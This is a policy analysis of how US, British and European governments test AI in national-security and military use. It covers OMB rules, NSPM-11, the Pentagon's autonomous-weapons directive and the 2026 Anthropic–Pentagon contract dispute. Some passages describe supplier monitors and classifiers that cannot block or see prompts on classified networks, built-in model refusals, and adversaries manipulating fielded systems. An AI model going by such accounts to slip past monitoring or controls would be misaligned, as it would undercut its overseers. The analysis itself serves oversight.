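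Before deployment, the agency must test the system in a way that reflects the results it expects in real-world use. Many agencies buy AI without getting the code or training data, so they must use other methods, such as querying the service and observing its answers, or sending the supplier test data and collecting the results. The second method relies on the supplier's honesty, and OMB separately advises agencies to check that suppliers have not trained a model on the test data.

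The agency must also complete an impact assessment. It covers the system's purpose, its expected benefit (supported by figures or a qualitative analysis), whether the data suit that purpose, costs, and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. It also includes a schedule for reassessment. Someone who had no part in developing the system reviews the assessment, but this reviewer works for the agency that wants the system and is therefore independent only of the project team. A named official signs to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency monitors the system, trains its operators, provides human oversight, and gives people affected by its decisions a human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate.

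Agencies can avoid some of these duties. Small, short pilot programs are exempt if the agency's Chief AI Officer, the senior official responsible for its AI, certifies them and the agency applies the practices where practicable. The officer can also waive a practice for a specific system after finding in writing that following it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this power, must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and must recertify it every year. The agency publishes a summary of each waiver and its justification, as far as law and government policy allow.

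M-25-21 requires the Pentagon to follow minimum practices for AI outside national security systems. Most other agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, but the Pentagon does not have to list its individual uses. If the Army tests a payroll chatbot as required, the public might still find no entry showing that the chatbot exists. The intelligence agencies are exempt from both the practices and the inventory.

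OMB refers agencies to "other policy" for national security systems. It names the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI, the intelligence community's ethics principles and the directive on autonomous weapons. It does not name National Security Memorandum 25, which was still in force and contained the most detailed rules for those systems.

### The 2024 framework for the excluded systems

The Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024. A companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, contained most of the working rules. It stated that all federal AI would come under either OMB's policy or the framework. The framework applied to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, and any other agency that used AI in a national security system.

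The framework prohibited nine uses. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, to infer a person's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. They could not remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Some of these prohibitions were conditional. For example, an agency could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, but only after rigorous testing and with trained staff responsible for the estimates. Under this rule, the targeting tool would have needed testing if it counted the people near a target.

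Agencies had to presume that a longer list of uses was high-impact, including real-time biometric tracking for military action, labelling someone a suspected terrorist, and producing finished intelligence analysis with AI alone. The framework left autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's directive. For high-impact uses, an agency had to weigh the benefits against the risks, assess the data, and test the system "in a realistic context". If the tests did not confirm that the system worked as intended and that its risks were under control, the agency was not supposed to use it. Where practicable, a reviewer not involved in developing the system would also evaluate it.

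The agencies' own staff, including soldiers, also had protections. If AI had contributed to an adverse decision about someone's job, medical diagnosis or access to classified information, the agency was to tell that person, as far as the law allowed. An analyst who lost a clearance after software flagged a pattern in their travel could in principle have learned of the software's role and disputed the result.

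As under M-25-21, a Chief AI Officer could waive the minimum practices for a particular system. A waiver lasted up to a year and could be renewed, and the national security adviser had to be notified within three days. The grounds included "exceptionally grave damage to national security" and, as in OMB's policy, an unacceptable impediment to critical operations.

Experts who responded in Just Security when the memorandum came out welcomed the framework but doubted that it would restrain much. Patel considered most of the prohibitions very narrow. She cited the word "solely" in the ban on tracking people for their speech, since an agency can usually point to another reason. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, warned that intelligence agencies would be grading their "own homework" if they both ran and oversaw the waiver process. Ashley Deeks, a former White House lawyer,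 observed that agencies had to report to the president and the national security adviser but not to Congress.

The minimum practices took effect by late April 2025, three months into President Trump's second term, and stayed in force for less than fourteen months. It is unclear how far agencies complied in that time.

### What NSPM-11 changed

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The White House said NSM-25 had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single suppliers.

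| | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | Nine listed uses, some of them conditional | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Testing before use | Realistic tests before any high-impact use | "Rigorous" testing of AI systems, with no stated timing |
| Inventories | Yearly list of high-impact uses, sent to the national security adviser | None, though a later policy must include reporting requirements |
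| Waivers | Up to one year, renewable, for named practices | None for testing, since the memorandum lists no practices to waive |
| Oversight officers | Chief AI Officer, governance board, and officials for privacy, civil liberties, transparency and safety | No new posts; commanders, directors and agency heads are accountable |
| Publication | Yearly waiver totals, added categories of restricted use, and oversight reports as far as secrecy allowed | No public reports required; some strategy and testing documents may appear |

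The change matters most for the intelligence agencies. M-25-21 already exempted them from the minimum practices on their ordinary systems, and the framework had supplied similar practices for their national security systems. Without the framework, they had no published, government-wide list of minimum practices for either kind of system, at least until a new policy replaced it. The phrase "associated guidance" plainly includes the framework, but NSPM-11 does not specify whether any testing instructions that agencies wrote to comply with the framework lapsed too.

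NSPM-11 rests on four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The assurance pillar contains the testing duty. Agencies must assure that the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House defines the terms as follows:

- Reliability is performing as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robustness is maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions.
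- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and correct it.

The definition of robustness is demanding enough that a triage program that failed on blast injuries would not meet it. But "designed to be" describes an intention, and a system designed to be robust can still fail in use. The pillar's separate sentence on TEVV requires agencies to assure confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability. Apart from reliability, these are mostly network security concerns. The sentence omits robustness, controllability and discrimination, the last of which the framework had required agencies to look for across demographic groups. The TEVV duty is broader than the framework's in one respect, since it is not limited to high-impact uses. The pillar also bars suppliers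 from being able to disable or alter systems without the government's approval.

The accountability pillar forbids the three uses in the table and requires all use of AI to respect the Constitution and privacy law. It makes commanders, directors and agency heads responsible at every level. Unlike the framework, it does not require anyone outside that line of command to check their work. The framework's privacy and civil liberties officers worked for the agencies too, but reported to their agency's head or principal deputy and had to produce a report at least once a year. Both documents disclaim any enforceable rights, so no one can sue under them.

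NSPM-11 also defines "AI incident response" to include handling technical malfunctions and degraded performance, but none of its operative provisions uses the term. The definition may be left over from an earlier draft, or it may be intended for later documents. NSPM-12 orders new standards for reporting incidents on national security systems, but these are cybersecurity standards. The 2014 law defines an incident as a threat to information or a breach of security rules, so a system that identifies the wrong building while its security is intact would not normally count.

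### The documents due in September and October 2026

The memorandum left most of the detail to four documents, with deadlines of 90 or 120 days.

| Document | Who prepares it | Due | Is it meant to be public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and OMB | About 3 September 2026 | Not stated |
| Classified annex | Not stated | About 3 September 2026 | No |
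| Joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, with guidance on baseline security practices | Director of National Intelligence, Pentagon and NSA director | About 3 October 2026 | Apparently, after White House review |
| Standard TEVV methods | Pentagon, through the NSA director, and Director of National Intelligence | About 3 October 2026 | "Where appropriate" |

It is unclear whether officials have issued any of the four. The annex is secret in any case, and the agencies may classify the testing methods. NSPM-11 also ordered an update of the directive on autonomous weapons by early September.

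The governance policy could restore much of what the framework contained. It must include "implementation and reporting requirements", and the White House wants it to be as consistent as possible with civilian rules such as M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". Following M-25-21 closely would bring back impact assessments, tests before deployment and documented waivers for the targeting tool. But M-25-21 exempts the intelligence agencies from those practices, and a policy that copied the exemption would not change the rules for the translation model.

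Most of those writing the policy run the systems it will govern. NSPM-12 re-established the Committee on National Security Systems with members from the Pentagon, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the NSA and OMB, and a chair from the National Security Council staff. The Commerce Department, which houses NIST and CAISI, may only recommend an adviser. NSPM-11 is also not addressed to any Commerce official, although the framework had named the commerce secretary among the department heads it covered.

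In cybersecurity, NSPM-12 keeps NIST's civilian standards as the baseline for national security systems unless the committee decides otherwise. AI testing could work the same way, with NIST's methods as the default and classified additions where a mission needs them. But NSPM-11 assigns the standard testing methods to the Pentagon, the NSA and the intelligence director, and does not mention NIST.

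### Opposing readings of the memorandum

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in Washington, responded within days. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC argued that NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to constitutional rights while discarding the prohibited uses, high-impact categories and minimum practices that had set out how agencies should protect them. EPIC also objected to wording about the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections also cover many noncitizens. This objection is fair, but the wording may have little practical effect. The accountability pillar separately requires agencies to respect constitutional protections, without limiting these to citizens, and a presidential memorandum cannot narrow those protections.

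Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, gave separate, more favourable assessments in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a collection from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, says the government is making assurance a condition of adopting AI models because it depends on models that it did not build and cannot replicate. He sees the memorandum as neither deregulation nor a simple push for speed. He expects agencies to test systems before deployment, monitor them in use and cut them off when they fail. Biden's approach relied on voluntary testing of frontier models through NIST, whereas the new one, he writes, "brings testing in-house".

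Parts of Nguyen's account go beyond the text of NSPM-11. He lists independent evaluation among the things the agencies will build, but the memorandum never mentions it, and it does not state that testing must come before deployment. He may be right about what the agencies intend, and the four documents could confirm it. He acknowledges that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it. He also finds that the memorandum leaves open whether the company that makes the model, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful use.

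Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging technology policy, finds "more continuity than change". He thinks that accountability through a human chain of command matches Biden's memorandum and what experts from both parties have long recommended. But he has doubts about implementation because, he argues, the administration has shown little respect for limits on executive power, and a framework based on accountability only works if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks.

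EPIC is more convincing about what was in force on 5 June 2026, because the new memorandum removed specific duties and promised a policy within 90 days without keeping the old rules in place until then. On principles, Horowitz is more convincing, since both presidents wanted tested systems and accountable commanders. Less was lost than a comparison of the two texts suggests, because the framework's prohibitions were narrow, its waivers were available on broad grounds and its enforcement was internal. The framework's clearest benefit to outsiders was modest, consisting of a yearly number of waivers and whatever the oversight officers could publish.

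Nguyen and Horowitz both want Congress to act. Nguyen wants the annual defence and intelligence bills to include the assurance and accountability provisions, the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, and money for independent evaluation. Before NSM-25 appeared, Deeks had argued for a statute on high-risk national security AI. A statute would be harder to undo than a memorandum. Patel warned in October 2024 that there was "no certainty" the new rules would survive a change of administration, and President Trump replaced them about nineteen months later without needing a vote.

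## How defence ministries test their own AI

Armed forces that are exempt from civilian AI rules usually have their own testing rules, and the U.S. Department of Defense's public rules are most detailed for weapons. Its *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, requires the armed services to test weapons with autonomous functions and have lawyers review them. Some weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before development and again before use.

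### Which weapons need senior approval

Suppose the US Army wants a small armed drone that flies to a ten-kilometre square, looks for enemy tanks and dives onto them. Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It is autonomous if it selects and engages targets itself once someone has activated it. A drone sent after one particular tank formation is therefore semi-autonomous. A drone that attacks any tank of a certain model in the square is autonomous, because a model of tank does not count as a specific group.

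Only the autonomous drone needs senior approval, but it is not always clear which drones count as autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for them one by one, it is uncertain whether a human selected the targets.

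The classification also depends on how the army intends to use the weapon. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as able to complete a whole mission while an operator watches. But according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to attack. A weapon used that way is semi-autonomous even if its software could do more. The directive forbids commanders to make such a weapon act autonomously without approval, whether by modifying it or by using it differently, although doing so may mainly require changing a setting and giving an order.

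The Pentagon's directive exempts some autonomous weapons from senior approval. These include defences that shoot down incoming missiles or drones to protect a base, a crewed ship or a deployed uncrewed vehicle, as long as an operator supervises them and they fire at equipment rather than people. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers, are also exempt. The Pentagon's purchasing rules must require officials to document each exemption before development and again before use. All exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. The directive does not apply to cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, mines or any system that is not a weapon.

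### From design to use

Before the Army begins formal development of the autonomous drone, it needs approval from the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They verify that the drone is designed to stay within the area and time its commander intends, and to stop or ask for instructions if it can't. They also check that the design takes account of the risk to people and objects that are not targets, that a test plan exists, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.

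The design must also let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, explains that a human must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously, without a person approving each attack. A Pentagon official nevertheless told the Washington news outlet NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That claim is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon.

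Developmental testing checks the drone's design against the specification while engineers are still building it. The Army might fly the drone over parked tanks, tractors and inflatable decoys in different weather and count its mistakes. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees this stage. Testers must try to hack the drone and analyse behaviour nobody anticipated. They must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the drone's algorithms on new data, which would matter if an enemy repainted its tanks.

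In operational testing of a drone, soldiers use it in conditions as close as possible to combat, against an opponent who tries to defeat it. A drone that met its specification can still fail this test if the specification assumed a clear radio signal. Testing must reflect "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Few civilian AI rules require anything similar, because systems such as a hospital's triage program don't face an opponent trying to fool them.

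The directive sets no pass mark, though the under secretary for research and engineering is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk. If the drone attacked one tractor in every 200 it saw, the officials could not tell from the directive whether that was acceptable.

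The legal review must cover all applicable domestic and international law, especially the law of war. The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, the treaty that requires weapons reviews, so the duty comes from the Pentagon's own directives. The lawyers need reliable test results because the legality of operating the drone near farms depends partly on how well it distinguishes tractors from tanks.

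Before the Army can use the drone, three officials must approve it in a second review, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research. This time they check that testers assessed its performance in realistic conditions, that operators can understand and deactivate it, and that someone will monitor it for changes that could cause failures. The rule covers any operational use, even of a prototype, so the Army would still need approval to use an experimental drone in combat.

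Later software changes need new tests to check that they have not weakened important safety features. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment, such as a move from desert to city, needs both senior approvals again if it goes beyond what the officials originally approved. These officials all work for the Pentagon, as does everyone in the working group that advises them.

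For at least the first seven years, no weapon went through the senior review. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that none had needed it, and FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reported before the 2023 update that no part of the department had yet triggered the process. Confusion about the policy may have been one reason. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that many people in the Pentagon wrongly believed it banned autonomous weapons.

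Since the update, the Pentagon has refused to discuss the reviews of particular weapons. In August 2023 a senior official said the new process had begun but the details were "not unclassified", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders can therefore read the criteria for approving the drone but cannot tell whether officials have ever applied them strictly enough to reject one.

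### Cuts to the independent test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs the part of the process most independent of the buyer. Congress created the office in 1983 because it did not trust the services to judge their own weapons. The director reports to the defense secretary and Congress, not to the service that wants the weapon. Under Directive 3000.09, the office oversees the standards for realistic testing, approves the operational test plans of major programmes and others it selects, and judges whether those weapons met the standards. The services still carry out the tests. If the office has not selected a small drone programme, nobody outside the Army checks its test plan, although the Army must still test the drone.

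In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46, made up of 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive. His memorandum also ended its contractor support. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require, and put the savings at more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, objected that such a small staff might be unable to oversee critical programmes properly.

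Each service has its own operational testers, so some of the office's work is duplicated. But those testers belong to the service that wants the weapon, so their work cannot fully replace the office's. AI also adds to the office's workload, because each substantial software update can require more testing. More cuts may follow, as the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

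### Waivers and the duty to tell Congress

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive both senior approvals at the request of any of the four officials who would otherwise give them. Other parts of the directive still require testing the drone and reviewing its legality, but the senior officials no longer have to verify that anyone has done this work.

Section 1061 of the 2026 defence authorisation act requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of each waiver under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The notice must explain the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified, though the secretary may add a classified annex. This lets the committees discuss at least the basic facts with staff who lack high clearances, but the law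 does not require anyone to publish the notice.

The committees cannot block a waiver under section 1061, and soldiers could be using the drone in combat before the notice arrives. No notice is required when the Army classifies a drone as semi-autonomous, because the drone then needs no approval that could be waived. A mistaken or convenient classification could therefore let a weapon bypass senior officials and Congress without anyone breaking the notification rule.

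The secretary must also send the same committees a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Section 1061 added legal reviews to the report's contents. Under an earlier law, the secretary must tell the committees about any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days and explain the reasons. If a new directive abolished the senior approvals, the Pentagon would have no waivers to report, but it would still have to explain why it abolished them.

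### The update ordered for September 2026

The Pentagon had until early September to update the directive, as NSPM-11 ordered, and must review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version by early December, and the 2023 text remains the latest public one.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, questioned the short deadline in a letter to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops, and warned that an enemy could trigger accidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. An ally might then stop letting US forces use its bases or airspace. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update, told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in its weapons.

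Horowitz's argument is stronger for soldiers who will stand near the weapon than for officials whose orders emphasise speed. In November 2026 Hegseth reissued guidance meant to reform the long approval processes for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). He is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a mission statement that calls for the military and industry to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap uncrewed systems. Neither plan changes the testing that the directive requires, but both leave less time to do it.

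Congress could limit the Pentagon's freedom to rewrite the review. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 defence bill that would put the existing process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would also require weapons to record the data and logic used to select targets, and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The test office would have to ensure that the weapons work in realistic conditions. This would expand its legal role at a time when the Pentagon was asking to cut the office's budget.

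### A language model bought for staff work

Suppose an Army headquarters buys access to a commercial language model that drafts briefings and summarises reports. The model is not a weapon, so Directive 3000.09 does not apply. It needs no senior approval or weapons review, and the operational test office will probably never see it. Like other software, it does need a security authorisation before it connects to a Pentagon network. That process checks whether an intruder could get in or data could leak out, but does little to measure how often the summaries are wrong.

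The remaining rules depend on the network and the use. On an unclassified network, M-25-21 would probably require tests if the model ranked civilian employees for dismissal, but not if it summarised meeting minutes.

On a classified network, both tasks would come under NSPM-11's general duty to test AI systems, which the law firm Crowell & Moring summarises as testing for security and reliability. The headquarters could have officers compare 200 summaries with the original reports and record every error, or it could count a short demonstration as the test. Until detailed methods apply, either approach might satisfy the memorandum's general wording.

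The Pentagon's AI principles, adopted in 2020, also apply to the model. They state that AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and that testing should cover those uses throughout a system's life. This is good advice but hard to apply to a language model, because users keep finding new uses for it. A test of how well the model summarises supply reports would be little help to an officer who asks it to compare two possible targets.

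Officers already use language models for tasks of that kind. NOTUS reports that models such as Claude and ChatGPT can analyse large amounts of data and help troops identify likely targets. It links scrutiny of this practice to a mistaken American strike on a girls' school in Iran, which a reportedly outdated record had labelled a military facility. NOTUS does not establish that a model caused the mistake. But a model that accurately summarises an outdated record could still contribute to such a strike, so a useful test would have to include the data and the officers as well as the model.

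It is unclear when a model used in this way becomes part of a weapon. The directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes weapon systems that point out possible targets to an operator or rank selected targets. A targeting function built into the drone's control station would fit that definition, but a separate program that gives a planner a list of buildings might not, even if the planner accepts every suggestion.

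The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes in *Defining Autonomy* that the Pentagon treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as itself a weapon system. More targeting software would then need testing and legal review under the directive. But software that only advised a human would probably count as semi-autonomous and still not need senior approval.

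### British and European rules

JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's November 2024 policy on "dependable" AI, applies across the ministry, so it would cover both the drone and the staff-work model. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, describes the policy's standard for human involvement as "appropriate human oversight", which is as flexible as the Pentagon's wording. The policy also makes senior officers within the ministry's organisations responsible for the proper use of AI. This makes it clearer who is to blame for an untested system, but those officers work for the ministry that buys it. The ministry has made the policy public, but it decides who may read the results of particular tests.

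The European Defence Agency, an EU body that helps member states cooperate on military equipment, published a white paper on trustworthy AI in defence in May 2025. The paper is not binding, and the agency cannot inspect a member state's weapons. Each defence ministry still decides who tests its AI, whether the tester is independent and who sees the results. But common test methods could save work. For example, two ministries that buy the same drone could compare their test results if both are willing to share them.

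### Whether military testing is stricter

Defenders of the exemptions sometimes argue that the armed forces already test more strictly than civilians do. The table compares the main rules.

| AI system | Who tests it? | Is the tester independent of the buyer? | Who can read the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US weapon with autonomous functions | The armed service buying it | Partly, where the operational test office oversees the programme | Pentagon officials; Congress receives some reports, and the test office publishes summaries on some programmes |
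| US military language model for staff work | The buyer, the supplier or both | No rule requires it | Mainly the buyer |
| British military AI | The ministry and its suppliers | Not of the ministry | Whoever the ministry allows |
| High-impact AI at a US civilian agency | The agency | The reviewer of the impact assessment is outside the project but inside the agency | The agency; the public sees an inventory and summaries of waivers |
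| High-risk AI under the EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The provider | Usually not, though some products need an outside assessor | Regulators can demand the file |

The claim is right about the written rules for autonomous weapons. M-25-21 requires neither testing against an enemy who adapts nor two rounds of approval by some of the department's most senior officials. The test office is also more independent than a civilian agency's reviewer.

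There is much less evidence about how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules. It keeps its reviews secret and has halved the staff of its most independent overseer. Even a careful review may rely on weak tests, since Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that existing military certification gives little guidance on measuring AI. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. More testing would address only part of that criticism, because a drone that reliably hits the right tank still kills people without a human choosing each target.

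The claim is mostly wrong for the language model. The Army's tests may be thorough, but only because the headquarters chose to make them so. A civilian agency using the same model for a high-impact purpose would have to follow more detailed steps or stop using it.

Even for weapons, an independent tester has limited power over the buyer. The operational test office can report that the drone attacks tractors, but it cannot stop the Army from using it. The defense secretary and the officials below him make that decision. A European regulator, by contrast, could order a company to withdraw a dangerous triage program from every hospital that had bought it.

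## Limits set by AI suppliers in military contracts

A company that sells AI to the armed forces can refuse to sell it for certain uses. Where the law exempts an agency from outside rules, the seller's terms may be the only limit from outside the government. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disputed two such terms in public and in court. The court papers give an unusually detailed account of what a supplier can control.

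### What a supplier can see and stop

Suppose the supplier of the Army headquarters' language model lets officers use it to summarise reports but not to choose targets. The supplier would state this limit in its usage policy, the part of the contract that lists permitted and forbidden uses. It could also train the model to refuse requests about targets, or run classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and block forbidden ones. On an ordinary commercial service, it could check activity logs and close the account of a customer who broke the rules.

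Suppliers lose most of these powers on a classified network. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the clearest account of this, describing Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users. A monitor gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could see neither the prompts nor the scores. Anthropic also could not change a model or shut it down after delivering it. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit", and an officer could have broken it without Anthropic finding out.

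Refusals that a model learns in training still work on a classified network, because they are part of the model. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave these refusals heavy weight in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority found that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. The California district court examined one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and found that the agency had been using the commercial version rather than Claude Gov.

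Anthropic's terms limited how the Pentagon could use Claude, but not how the Pentagon tested it. Before approving each new model, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies gave it realistic prompts and compared its answers with a baseline and with people's answers. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these tests.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it received a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The terms had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

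In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic set limits on the use of Claude in weapons because, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon, the model was not yet reliable enough for this use. On surveillance, he argued that existing law had not anticipated AI. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports his warning that AI could combine location records, browsing history and social contacts, each innocuous alone, into a full portrait of any American's life.

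On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might let someone sabotage or spy on government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

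Amodei refused on 26 February. In Anthropic's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, he accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that it had the right to choose its contractors. But he called the two threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. DW reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said on social media earlier that day that the Pentagon had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance. If so, Anthropic's surveillance term would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, and the Pentagon's main objection was to a supplier having any say.

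### The designation and the lawsuits

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that already relied on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and told companies that do business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed the formal papers, which relied on a memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned of "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the contract wording, saying, "I think we are very close here."

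Hegseth had made each designation under a different law, so each needed its own lawsuit, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief. The older law, section 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Section 4713, which dates from 2018, refers to "any person" who may sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. The second definition is easier to apply to an American company that had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

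| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California over section 3252 and in Washington over section 4713 |
| 26 March | The California court blocks the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the section 4713 designation |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
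| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the section 4713 designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

The California court found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair process. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court noted that the government had not explained anywhere in its record why the Pentagon's own tests could not find hidden biases before a model went into use.

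The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. It pointed to the built-in restrictions and to a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. The California court had found little substance in that dispute. An Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor a question, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use.

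At the hearing in May, two of the three judges stressed how unpredictable AI is. "This is a fundamental black box," said Judge Neomi Rao, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a good reason to test every supplier's models, but a weak reason to exclude a single supplier.

Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, while Congress's record suggests that legislators had other threats in mind (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably take the case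 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

Unless the full court reverses the ruling, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. The designations are narrower than Hegseth's announcement. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told the California court that the section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude in work for other customers.

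### The NSA and the other suppliers

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, but it reportedly began using Anthropic's new model, Mythos, around April 2026, while the section 4713 designation was in force. Anthropic had announced on 7 April that it would make Mythos available for defensive cybersecurity work. The California court cited news reports of the NSA's use and of OMB preparing to let other agencies use the model, and thought such collaboration hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because an agency might want to examine a powerful model without trusting its maker in a war. It is unclear whether the NSA had a formal exception, whether it was testing Mythos or relying on it, and which terms applied.

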